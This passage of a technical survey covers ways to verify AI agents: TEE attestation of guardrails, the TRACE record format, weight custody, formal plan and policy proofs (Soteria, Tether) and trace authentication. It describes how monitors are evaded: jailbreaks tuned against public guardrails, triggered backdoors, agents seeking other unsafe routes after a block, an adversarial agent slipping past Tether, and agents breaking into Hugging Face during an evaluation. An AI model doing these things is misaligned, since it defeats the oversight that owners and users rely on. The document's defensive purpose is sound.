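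The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. This confirms that the researchers implemented the hashes and signatures correctly. The tests do not cover an attack from inside the wrapper, which Jin and colleagues consider possible. If the private agent could run arbitrary commands in the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail while m stayed the same. They suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code, which would rule out many agents that need their own code.

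The guardrails and the agent's responses were 25 to 38% slower inside the TEE than outside it. With Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. A fact-checking guardrail that searches the web took about 20 seconds instead of 16. Producing the report added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. Rent was 18.5 times as high, at 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04 for a small ordinary server. This is mainly because a Nitro enclave keeps its whole operating system and all its software in memory, so it needs a larger machine. Running the server all month costs roughly 140 dollars instead of 8, which a business could easily afford but a hobbyist with a free chatbot might not.

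Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise any of this as proof of safety. In their test on a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was in fact unsafe. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56 out of 1. An honest developer with a valid proof would therefore still let through almost half the unsafe content in such a test. A dishonest developer could do worse by studying the guardrail's code, which has to be public, finding wording that gets past it (a jailbreak), and building that wording into the private agent. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside misleading advice.

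The working demonstration has a further gap because it hashes only the agent's response and leaves out the user's question. In the demonstration, a user on the messaging service Telegram asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it and attaches a report. A developer could present a genuine answer as the reply to a different question, especially if the answer is a short yes or no. The full version prevents this by hashing both, as Hash(x, r).

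### When the verifier cannot read the code

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows what went into it. If the shop sent its customers the hash of a closed-source agent, the customers could check only that the same program answered yesterday and today, or that two of them got the same version. Omega's proof has the same limit, since the user has to know which configuration to require.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and cryptographic technology, separates two doubts that a user may have. The first is whether the operator ran the program it claims to run, which a trusted computer can settle with a certificate. The certificate doesn't help with the second, which is whether the program reflects what people want from it.

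Publishing the code settles the second doubt only for people who can judge the code. Jin and colleagues expect that most users will not evaluate guardrails and will rely on a community of researchers to identify good ones. They also point out that publication helps a dishonest developer find a jailbreak. A secret guardrail would be harder to defeat, but its hash would mean nothing to the user. Despite the risk of jailbreaks, Proof-of-Guardrail publishes the guardrail and keeps only the agent secret.

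The shop could instead let an auditor read the code and sign a statement about the measurement, as in property attestation. Jin and colleagues doubt this suits agents that operate across many platforms, where no single auditor has everyone's trust. The auditor would also need to see the prompts and other material the developer wants to protect.

Another proposal is to run the audit inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues attribute it to *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl and others. In outline, the TEE loads a public test program and the private model together, and the hardware signs a report that ties the model's hash to its test results. A user who later talks to a model with the same hash then has evidence that it passed, although no outsider has seen the weights. Researchers have built similar schemes for accuracy and fairness, partly because zero-knowledge proofs of the same facts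 still require too much computation.

The result holds only for what the hash covers. If the audit measured the model alone, the shop could add a different prompt or different tools afterwards, and the result would be weak evidence about the refund agent. If it measured the whole agent, the shop would have to repeat the audit after every change to the prompt. Jin and colleagues consider their own method more flexible, because a developer can adopt a guardrail that others have already tested. Any audit also misses behaviour that its tests do not trigger, as Su and colleagues showed with their altered agents. Running the tests in a TEE guarantees that they were run and reported honestly, but does not make them more thorough.

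### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail use different report formats, so an auditor who deals with several suppliers would need different software for each. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common format. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, presented it in June 2026 and in August contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

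PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the package's page on the main index of Python software, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. A single signed file contains the following parts, most of which use an existing standard:

| Part of the record | What the sample contains | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Time of issue and a public key | EAT, a format for signed claims about a device |
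| Subject | An identifier for the agent | SPIFFE, for naming running software |
| Model | Supplier, name, version and hash of the weights | SPDX and CycloneDX, for listing components |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and launch measurement | RATS, the architecture behind remote attestation |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, with the setting "enforce" | None named |
| Data class | "Confidential" | None named |
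| Tool transcript | Hash of the list of calls, and their number (3) | MCP and A2A, for contact with tools and other agents |
| Build provenance | Who built the software, and its hash | SLSA, for tracing how software was made |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict, "affirming" | EAR, for attestation results |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in a public log | SCITT, for logs that only accept additions |

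Suppose an auditor is investigating a bad refund weeks later. The auditor could check the record's signature without contacting the shop, and could use the log entry to confirm that nobody had replaced the record since. The record would show which policy file the agent ran under, but only a hash of the three tool calls. The auditor could use that hash to confirm that nobody had edited the shop's full list of calls, but could not use it to recover the list if the shop had deleted it.

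A TRACE record does not solve the closed-code problem either. The model in the sample is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public, so an outsider can't compute their hash and compare it with the one in the record. Likewise, unless the shop hands over the policy file, an auditor can't use its hash to confirm that the policy was R1 to R3.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, an IETF draft by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), proposes another candidate, a format that records the conversation itself, including messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. The format also works with SCITT logs and the RATS architecture. It would give an auditor more to examine than TRACE does, but it would also reveal more to anyone else who obtained the record, which could be a problem for the shop under R3.

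According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE cited the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation to argue that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE is right about this, and a trustworthy record would help investigators. Its chief executive also claimed that general adoption of its TRACE format would let companies prove what their agents actually did, but the record can cover only the tool calls that pass through the attested software. If an agent made calls over another network route, the transcript would omit them and the signature would still be valid.

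The backers have a commercial interest in TRACE. The Linux Foundation names AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, as its developers, though Technology Innovation Institute (2026) lists Microsoft only as a supporter. AMD and Intel make processors that produce this kind of evidence, and OPAQUE sells a platform built on them. OPAQUE (2026) announced in February that it had raised 24 million dollars at a valuation of about 300 million. The investors included Intel's venture arm and the Abu Dhabi council to which TII belongs. OPAQUE also created the Confidential Computing Summit, where it presented TRACE, and now hosts the event with the Linux Foundation.

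Those ties mean that support for the format so far comes mostly from companies that would gain if customers came to expect hardware evidence. They don't make the format unsound, and anyone can inspect its open specification. The Linux Foundation points to nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems download packages too, so the figure does not show how many organisations use TRACE. It is also unclear who will do the technical work. The Linux Foundation announced that an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI would do it, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the group from their statements.

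### Releasing model weights only to approved software

The evidence in TRACE is for owners and auditors. Model suppliers want to stop customers from copying the weights or using them in unapproved software. A key broker can enforce these restrictions, but it needs a record of which software the supplier has approved for each model.

A weight custody manifest is a signed file that contains this information. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explained the proposal in September 2026 in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software, which runs the model, and the hardware evidence that a server must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign it. The broker stores the identity of the trusted manifest in advance,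 because otherwise an attacker could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it as valid.

When a server requests the key, the broker compares its attestation report with the manifest and checks that nobody has withdrawn the approval. A nonce and a temporary public key tie the report to the server that asked, so an attacker can't get the key by forwarding another server's report. The server must also renew its permission at regular intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

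Siddique ran a small example in which the broker released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The example tested only the broker's decision, because it used made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, with no TEE or real weights. The reference software also passed all 91 of its conformance tests, which Siddique describes as a self-test, not independent certification. The tests do not include the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence.

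NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes a similar arrangement for NVIDIA hardware. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the machines' operator is trusted for availability and a correct launch, but not with unencrypted weights or keys.

Siddique also points out that the approved software may itself leak the weights. If the supplier approves software that has a function for exporting them, that function will also work inside the TEE. The weights can also leak before they reach the server. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, which describes how to run a private model in a TEE, covers only the time when the model is computing answers and leaves out dangers such as insecure backups.

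The manifest gives the shop much less assurance than it gives the supplier, because it can confirm that the server is running the model the supplier signed but doesn't cover the refund agent's prompt, harness or tools. The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends using the same mechanism for agents themselves. After attestation, each agent would get a short-lived identity instead of a permanent password for the services it uses, so a credential stolen from the refund agent would soon expire.

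## Proving before the run that code and plans obey the policy

The shop could test its refund agent on made-up complaints before giving it access to the payment function, but the tests would cover only the cases somebody tried. If the agent breaks R2 in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, and a shop with 10,000 conversations a month should expect one violation a month. If the violation depends on a trigger, as in the altered agents of Su and colleagues, ordinary tests may never find it. Static verification analyses the code or plan without running it. A proof that a plan can't break R2 holds for every order and every complaint, as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

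A proof also comes before any money moves, which matters because a refund sent to a stranger's card is hard to recover. Refusing individual calls during the run doesn't always let the agent complete the task properly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. In one study of customer-service tasks, a safeguard stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but the agents then tried other unsafe routes. In most settings they finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without a violation. This result comes from a single study and still needs replication, but it is a reason to check the whole route in advance, so that the agent doesn't start on one that ends at a refused call.

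### Why every analyser rejects some safe programs

No checker can correctly decide for every program whether it could ever refund money to the wrong card and so break R1. Such a checker could also tell whether any given calculation finishes. If a calculation makes no refunds, and we add a last line that sends 10 euros to a stranger's card, the new program breaks R1 exactly if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every calculation whether it finishes. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have. It does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether the word "refund" appears in it.

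A sound analyser never approves an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones. Suppose the harness copies a number a into b and then refunds 100 + a − b euros, which is always 100 euros. An analyser that records only the range of each variable has a and b both between 0 and 500, so it calculates that the refund could reach 600 euros and rejects the program. A more precise analyser that also tracks the fact that a equals b would approve it. Rice's theorem implies that this analyser will also fail to approve some safe program.

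Two other ways around the theorem matter for agents. A program's author can supply the proof, so that the analyser doesn't have to find it, or write the program in a restricted language that makes proofs easier to find.

### Programs that carry their own proof

George Necula proposed in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it is safe. The exchange works as follows:

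1. The host, meaning the computer that will run the program, publishes its safety rules in formal logic.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys them.
3. The host reads the program and works out for itself the logical statement that must be true for the program to be safe, called the verification condition.
4. The host checks, line by line, that the proof establishes exactly this statement, and runs the program only if it does.

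Finding a proof can take an expert weeks, but checking one is mechanical, so the host needs only a small checking program and doesn't have to trust the producer. If somebody alters the program on the way, the verification condition usually changes and the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program is also safe. In experiments that Necula and Peter Lee published in 1996, an operating system accepted small programs for filtering network traffic in this way. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran with no further checks.

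This answers the objection that Haldar and colleagues raised to attestation, because the proof is about behaviour. The host can accept any version with a valid proof, so it needs no list of approved hashes. The problem is also the reverse of the one with 1990s mobile agents, since here the host protects itself from the visiting program. The rules in this early work were mostly low-level, such as which parts of memory a program may read. A host that wanted proof of R2 would first have to define a refund in logic.

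### Model checking of hand-written agents

Before language models, programmers wrote an agent's decision rules themselves, so a verifier could examine every decision the agent might make. In AgentSpeak, a language for such agents, a rule consists of an event, the beliefs the agent must hold for the rule to apply, and the actions to take. For example, when a customer asks for a refund and the agent believes the order is under the limit, the agent pays the refund. Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and colleagues (2006) translated AgentSpeak programs into a form that existing model checkers could read. A model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible event and choice, and records each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state that violates the policy, it returns the steps that led there.

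The number of states limits this method. If refunds come in multiples of 50 euros up to 200, and a manager has either approved the order or not, one order has 5 × 2 = 10 states, which a person could check by hand. Twenty orders together have 10^20 states. Engineers can often avoid checking them all by showing that orders don't affect each other and then checking only one.

A language model is harder to check because it has no decision rules for the checker to follow. If the checker assumes that the model might make any call, it immediately finds a run in which the agent refunds the wrong card. Researchers have found two ways to get a useful proof anyway. They have the model commit to a plan and prove that the plan obeys the policy, or they let the model propose any call and prove that the gate between it and the tools enforces the policy.

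### Proving a plan before the agent acts on it

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes its plan in a small formal language. The system, also called Soteria, tries to prove that the plan obeys the policy before the agent calls any tool.

A plan in this language is a flowchart. Each state makes at most one tool call, and conditions called guards decide which state comes next. Every path ends in success or in a safe stop. Plans can't contain loops, so the verifier can go through the states in order and finish, which it could not always do for an arbitrary program.

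The verifier also needs a contract for each tool, which states what must hold before a call (the precondition) and what the tool guarantees afterwards (the postcondition). Policy specifications, which are logical formulas over the execution trace, express rules that connect several calls, such as "look up the order before refunding it". A language model drafts the contracts and specifications from the written policy and the tool descriptions, and people then compare the drafts with the policy clause by clause.

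The refund agent shows how such a proof works. A customer wants 150 euros back, and the model proposes this plan, in which T is the total already refunded on the order:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetch the order, including T and the card that paid | CHECK |
| CHECK | None | PAY if T ≤ 50, otherwise ASK |
| ASK | Ask the manager, and store the answer as A | DECIDE |
| DECIDE | None | PAY if A is yes, otherwise STOP |
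| PAY | Refund 150 euros to the card that paid | DONE |

For a refund of a euros, R2 requires that T + a ≤ 200 or that A is yes. With a = 150, this becomes T ≤ 50 or A is yes. The verifier must show that this condition holds whenever the plan reaches PAY.

To do so, it computes for each state a formula that covers every situation in which the plan could be there. He and colleagues call this formula the symbolic state and write it Σ(s). At LOOKUP the verifier knows nothing about T. After the lookup it knows only what the tool's postcondition guarantees, here that T is not negative. Each guard adds a condition, and where two paths meet, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". Two paths lead to PAY, so

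Σ(PAY) = (0 ≤ T ≤ 50) or (T > 50 and A is yes)

The verification condition is that Σ(PAY) implies R2's requirement. On the path from CHECK, T is at most 50, so the new total is at most 200. On the path from DECIDE, A is yes. The verifier can therefore show that the condition holds for every possible T without trying individual values.

If the model had left out the guard and gone straight from LOOKUP to PAY, the verifier could have established only that T ≥ 0, which does not imply T ≤ 50. With T = 100, for example, refunds on the order would total 250 euros. A guard of T ≤ 60 would also fail, because T = 55 would bring the total to 205 euros.

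Soteria performs three checks of this kind. It hands the verification conditions to Dafny, an automated program verifier.

- **Contracts.** Whenever the plan calls a tool, what the verifier knows at that point must imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** The plan must not get stuck. If the model had written "PAY if T < 50, ASK if T > 50", an order with exactly 50 euros refunded would have nowhere to go. The plan must also have no state that it can never reach.
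- **Policy compliance.** Every path must satisfy every policy specification by the time it ends.

The policy check needs a record of the past, so the verifier adds a step counter, a log of the calls to each relevant tool, and a map of which tool results went into each variable. These exist only in the proof. In an example from He and colleagues, an airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. The formula requires that, for every cancellation in the log, an earlier check on the same reservation returned "no flights flown". The model's plan looks up the reservation, checks that the customer booked within 24 hours, and cancels. On that path the logs contain a cancellation but no flown-status check, so the formula is false. Dafny reports the failing rule, and the model uses the report to repair the plan.

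The map of results lets the shop require that a refund amount come from the order record and not from the customer's message. This catches a model that copies the amount from a complaint saying "I paid 900 euros". The requirement is weak on its own because an amount calculated as ten times the price in the order record would also meet it.

Long plans are hard for the model to write correctly, so Soteria keeps a library of proved sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's contract without examining its steps again. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria proved 65 of 68 plans within the allowed retries with this library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If the retries run out, Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan and warns the model about the rules it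 couldn't prove the plan follows.

### What the plans achieved

The model that carries out the plan can still depart from it. Soteria therefore shows the model the remaining steps as a guide and runs a monitor that refuses any call that would violate a rule. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan, so it would refuse even a harmless lookup of a second reservation if the customer asked for one midway.

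He and colleagues tested the guided version with four models on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, and the Toolathlon tasks involve long sequences of work on files and documents. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without violating a rule. The table compares Soteria with the best result among four alternatives, which were the model with no safeguards and three systems that check each action.

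| Model | Airline: best alternative / Soteria | Retail: best alternative / Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative / Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% / 60% | 20% / 35% | 2% / 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% / 62% | 39% / 46% | 2% / 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% / 70% | 32% / 56% | 5% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% / 88% | 47% / 90% | 12% / 19% |

Soteria had no violations in any of these runs, while every alternative had some. Soteria's result was due more to the monitor than to the proofs, because a model can ignore a proved plan. When He and colleagues removed the monitor on the airline tasks but kept the proved plans and sub-plans, 12 violations remained with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash.

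The plans did the most to help Opus finish tasks. In retail tasks without safeguards, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it did so in all of them. On Toolathlon, however, Soteria's caution lowered the completion rate. Soteria completed 19% of the tasks, while Opus alone completed 30%, counting runs that broke rules.

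The advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the systems that check each action, averaged 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

They scored every system against the same 98 formulas that Soteria's monitor enforces, and corrected some formulas while auditing the results. The score of zero therefore shows that the monitor enforces its formulas, but an error in a formula would affect both the monitor and the score. The proofs also assume that the tools behave as their contracts specify. Soteria stops the run if a tool's result contradicts its contract, but only after the tool has acted. Soteria could also miss a payment function that secretly paid another card but reported success.

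In conversations, Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message, which makes it expensive. An airline task cost 80 cents with Opus, up from 32 cents without safeguards, and 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini, up from 3 cents. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria cut Opus's cost on them from 97 cents to 43 by avoiding wasted steps.

### Two refunds of 125 euros

Suppose the shop had formalised R2 as "no refund above 200 euros without approval". A customer returns a kettle and a toaster from the same order, and the agent refunds 125 euros for each. A verifier would correctly prove that a plan with these two calls obeys the formalised rule, because each refund is below 200 euros. But the agent has refunded 250 euros on the order without approval, which breaks R2.

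| Call on the same order | Limit on each refund | Limit on the running total |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 125 | Allowed | Allowed, total now 125 |
| Refund 125 | Allowed, although 250 has now been paid | Refused, because the total would be 250 |
| Refund 75 instead | Allowed | Allowed, total now 200 |

None of the 98 formulas in Soteria's tests adds up amounts across calls. Four of them govern the vouchers that the airline agent may send after a cancelled or delayed flight. They check each voucher's recipient, flight and amount, but a second voucher for the same flight would satisfy all four.

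A correct version of R2 must keep track of past refunds. Let T(o) be the total refunded on order o, and let L(o) be its limit, which is 200 euros until a manager approves a higher one. The policy gate allows a refund of amount a only if T(o) + a ≤ L(o), and then increases T(o) by a. The proof must show that T(o) ≤ L(o) for every order, however many calls the agent makes.

No verifier can go through an unlimited number of runs one by one. Induction avoids this by showing that the claim holds at the start and that no single step can make it false. At the start every total is 0, which is below 200. After that, only four things can happen:

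- The gate refuses a call, and nothing changes.
- The gate allows a refund of a euros on order o. The new total is T(o) + a, which the gate has just compared with L(o). The other orders stay as they were.
- A manager raises L(o). The total stays the same, so it is still below the limit.
- The agent calls some other tool, and neither number changes.

The claim therefore holds after any number of steps. The same proof fails for the limit on each refund, as it should, because T ≤ 200 and a ≤ 200 do not imply T + a ≤ 200. For example, if T = a = 125, then T + a = 250.

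The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its calls, so it also holds for a hijacked agent or a different model. But it assumes that refunds happen one at a time. If the shop runs two copies of the agent, both could read a total of 0 and pay 125 euros before either records its payment. The gate has to check and update the total in one indivisible operation, and every refund has to go through it, including those staff make by hand.

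### Proofs about rules that remember

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) applies this kind of proof to coding agents, which can run any command on a computer. Its main goal is close to R3: preventing leaks of confidential data. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to a public website but may not send out a file with the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that checks one command at a time must allow both or refuse both.

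The Tether system gives every file a label from Public to Secret, and a copy inherits the label of the original. After the copy, the report has the inventory's label, so Tether blocks the second upload. The label would still carry over if the agent first passed the data through five temporary files. The model's working memory also has a label, which rises when the model reads something confidential.

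A command's text often doesn't reveal what the command does, since it may start a script. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its system calls (requests to the operating system). It translates these calls into 11 basic actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

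Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean 4, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, so the policy that the monitor enforces is the same text that the proof is about. The statement they prove has the form

for every sequence of actions, of any length: the policy never allows the system to reach a bad state

A language model tries either to write the proof, usually by induction, or to find a sequence that reaches the bad state. Lean then checks the result with a small, trusted program, so a mistake by the language model can't produce a false guarantee. Proof-carrying code divides the work the same way. VeriGuard, an earlier system, similarly has a language model write checking code that a program verifier examines.

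Sistla and colleagues proved seven such statements for the 24 rules in their test policy. One is that Secret data never enters the model's working memory if the run starts without any. Another is that Secret data never reaches an outside host.

Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two collections of realistic software tasks, some of which had a hidden harmful goal. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and wrongly interfered with 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). They compared it with the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model judges each command. With its default rules, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%.

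These figures exclude runs that Tether could not fully trace and interpret, such as those that used background processes or databases, though a stricter policy could block many of these without interpreting them. By the researchers' count, 28% of the runs in one collection and 22% in the other required judging content, such as spotting harmful code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit, which no formal monitor can do. The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the false alarm rate could be higher on new work.

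The proofs cover the 11 basic actions but not the translation from system calls, which Sistla and colleagues could only test. When they set an adversarial agent against an early version of Tether, 40% of its attacks succeeded, partly because Tether missed a way of giving one file two names. After two rounds of repairs, no attacks succeeded across ten tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't prove the translation correct.

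Tether cannot yet enforce R2 because its rules can compare labels but can't count or add. The researchers leave counting and adding to future work. A monitor of this kind also can't guarantee that something will happen, such as a confirmation email after every refund. Soteria can check that every successful path in a plan includes the email, and at the end of the task it checks that the agent sent the email.

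### Analysing the agent's source code

The harness and many tools are ordinary programs, so a verifier can also analyse them before the shop puts the agent into service. Many software kits for building agents have developers lay out an agent's work as a graph, with boxes for the steps and arrows for their possible order. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that extracts such graphs from four popular kits. The tool runs six checks on each graph's structure and compares the graph with rules about order, such as "approval comes before payment". If the shop's developers had left an arrow from the order lookup straight to the payment, the tool would report the path. All 15 rules the researchers tried could be written in the tool's rule language, and the checks took less than a second even for graphs with 5,000 boxes. The checks found structural defects in workflow patterns from real use. A graph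 does not show whether the approval covers the right amount, though, and the paper recommends also checking the agent during the run.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) presents a tool that checks the code and settings around the model for security flaws. It searches Python programs for places where untrusted text reaches a dangerous operation, for passwords left in files, and for tool connections with more permissions than they need. In 22 test programs with 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. For the refund agent, a typical finding would be an order-lookup tool that inserts a customer's text directly into a database command.

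Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched a much larger collection, 6,549 public agent projects, for loops that nothing reliably stops. Their tool reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model as long as its output requested another web search, and each round added to the text the model had to read. The developers had set no maximum. A similar loop in the refund agent could repeat a payment every time the bank's reply failed to arrive. Most of the tool's reports were right, but these counts don't measure how many loops it missed.

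Such tools could also help check the contracts that Soteria assumes are correct. Hou and colleagues mention work by Adam and others that analyses a tool's code to summarise its effects and checks whether the tool runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The shop could compare such a summary with the contract for its payment function, but this requires the function's code, which a payment company may not provide. The method in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) collects similar evidence for auditors, including an agent's effects on the outside world and the safeguards on those effects, but doesn't enforce a policy.

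Attackers can't exploit every flaw in an agent's code. *AgentLens* (2026) objects that static analysis can't determine whether the model would ever choose to call a vulnerable tool, or whether a safeguard would stop the call during the run. It reports that Agent Audit found no confirmed vulnerabilities in Langflow, a widely used program for building agents. This comparison deserves some caution because *AgentLens* presents a rival auditing method, but the objection is sound if the aim is to find exploitable flaws. If the aim is to guarantee that the agent can't break a rule, the shop would want to remove a dangerous path even if the model doesn't currently take it, because a new model or an injected instruction could change that.

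### Plans made during the run

The strongest objection to static verification of AI agents is that an agent decides what to do only after it starts. An agent handling complaints for a shop, for example, reads a complaint, looks up the order, gets an unexpected reply and changes its plan. An analysis done when the shop installed the agent covers the harness and the tools, but not a plan the model makes three weeks later.

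A verifier can check a plan whenever one appears, as long as it finishes before the agent acts. Soteria does this after every customer message. In the airline tests, planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per message, depending on the model, and 5 to 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases. The plan doesn't have to predict what a lookup will return, since guards can provide a branch for each possibility, as with T ≤ 50 in the refund plan.

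This works well for procedures that the shop can describe in advance. It works less well for open-ended tasks, such as finding out why a delivery system keeps losing parcels, because the agent can't list the branches before it has investigated. Soteria's ban on loops also excludes plans that retry until they succeed. For such tasks, the proof about the gate is more useful because it holds for any sequence of calls and needs no plan. It guarantees that the total stays within the limit, but not that the agent will finish the job.

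Some steps also need judgement, such as deciding from a photograph whether a kettle arrived broken. Soteria's language lets a plan send such questions to the language model. The verifier assumes only that the answer has the properties the plan specifies, and Soteria checks those properties when the answer arrives. The plan can require the answer to be "yes" or "no", but can't require it to be true. If a planted instruction causes the model to classify an undamaged kettle as broken, the agent can refund 150 euros to the card used for payment, and the proof that it obeyed R1 and R2 is still correct.

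## Proving that a recorded run or action was valid

A proof about the refund agent's policy gate covers every possible sequence of calls, but it doesn't show a customer whether the shop was using that gate on a given day. An attestation report could show this, but only to a customer who trusts the chip maker and the measured software. Some researchers want evidence that doesn't require trusting the machine or the agent. In their schemes, whoever runs the agent produces a record or proof, which anyone can check, that a particular result came from a given program or that a particular action satisfies a given rule.

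### Replaying a mobile agent's log

Giovanni Vigna worked out an early version for the mobile agents of the 1990s, first in a workshop paper, *Protecting Mobile Agents through Tracing* (1997), and then in *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (1998). Zwierko and Kotulski describe the method, which has four steps:

1. The host runs the agent and logs an identifier for every statement it executes.
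2. If a statement depends on something outside the agent, such as a price from the host's database, the host signs that entry. Statements that use only the agent's own variables need no signature, because anyone with the code can recompute them.
3. When the agent leaves, the host sends off a hash of the log and keeps the log itself.
4. If a result later looks suspicious, the owner requests the log, compares it with the hash and runs the agent's code again on the logged values.

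Suppose an agent looking for the cheapest kettle arrives with a best offer of 30 euros. Line 1 of its code asks the host for a price, line 2 compares the price with the best offer, and line 3 replaces the best offer if the new price is lower. The host charges 35 euros but overwrites the best offer with its own anyway. If its log omits line 3, the replay ends with 30 euros, not 35. If the log includes line 3, the replay fails because the code can't reach that line with a price of 35. The replay would succeed if the host logged a price of 29 euros, but then the host would have signed an offer at 29. The hash from step 3 prevents the host from writing a better log after the owner starts investigating.

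The logs take up a lot of space because they grow with every statement the agent runs, and the host has to keep them for every visit. The method also doesn't work for agents that run several threads at once, or on systems that rearrange code to make it run faster. The owner checks a run only when something looks wrong, so a host may never be checked if its cheating doesn't look suspicious.

*A protocol to detect malicious hosts attacks by using reference states* (1999) describes a protocol in which the next host on the route checks each run immediately, whether or not anyone suspects cheating. Two neighbouring hosts could presumably still evade this check by cooperating. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* describes an audit for networks that pool many computers, which is highly likely to catch a host that claims work it never did. Random checks are effective against hosts that cheat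 repeatedly. If an owner replays one run in 20, chosen at random, a host that cheats in 50 runs has about an 8% chance of escaping every check.

An owner can't replay a language model statement by statement when the supplier keeps the weights secret. *Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, an earlier thesis from the University of Southampton, treats the agent as a black box and logs only its inputs and outputs, not the statements it executes.

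### Authenticating what an AI agent did

Many AI agents use a model run by an outside supplier, while the host runs only the harness, the software around the model. The host can change the prompt, replace the model's answer or write the agent's messages itself. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. The paper's framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), lets a verifier check that a message came from the agent, even if the host is malicious.

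They define an agent as a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools. At each step the core reads the transcript h, which contains everything so far, and produces

Core(h) = (y, T)

where y is text and T is a set of tool calls. The harness carries out the calls and adds the results to the transcript. The execution trace τ lists the text, calls and results of every step. It is valid if the declared core and tools really produced each entry. A message m, which may be an answer to a user or the input to a tool, is authentic if it appears in a valid trace.

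An authentication scheme has two algorithms. Prove(m, τ) produces a proof π, and Verify(m, π) accepts or rejects it. The scheme must be complete, meaning it accepts every honest message, and sound, meaning a host has only a negligible chance of getting a false message accepted.

VET builds π from smaller proofs. Suppose the refund agent pays back 40 euros on order 17. The verifier needs evidence of three events:

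- The model read the complaint and asked for order 17.
- The lookup tool returned a price of 40 euros.
- The model read the complaint and the tool's reply, and asked for a refund of 40 euros.

The verifier must also check that the text in the third event contains exactly the reply from the second. Otherwise the host could show the model a forged order record even if every separate proof were genuine.

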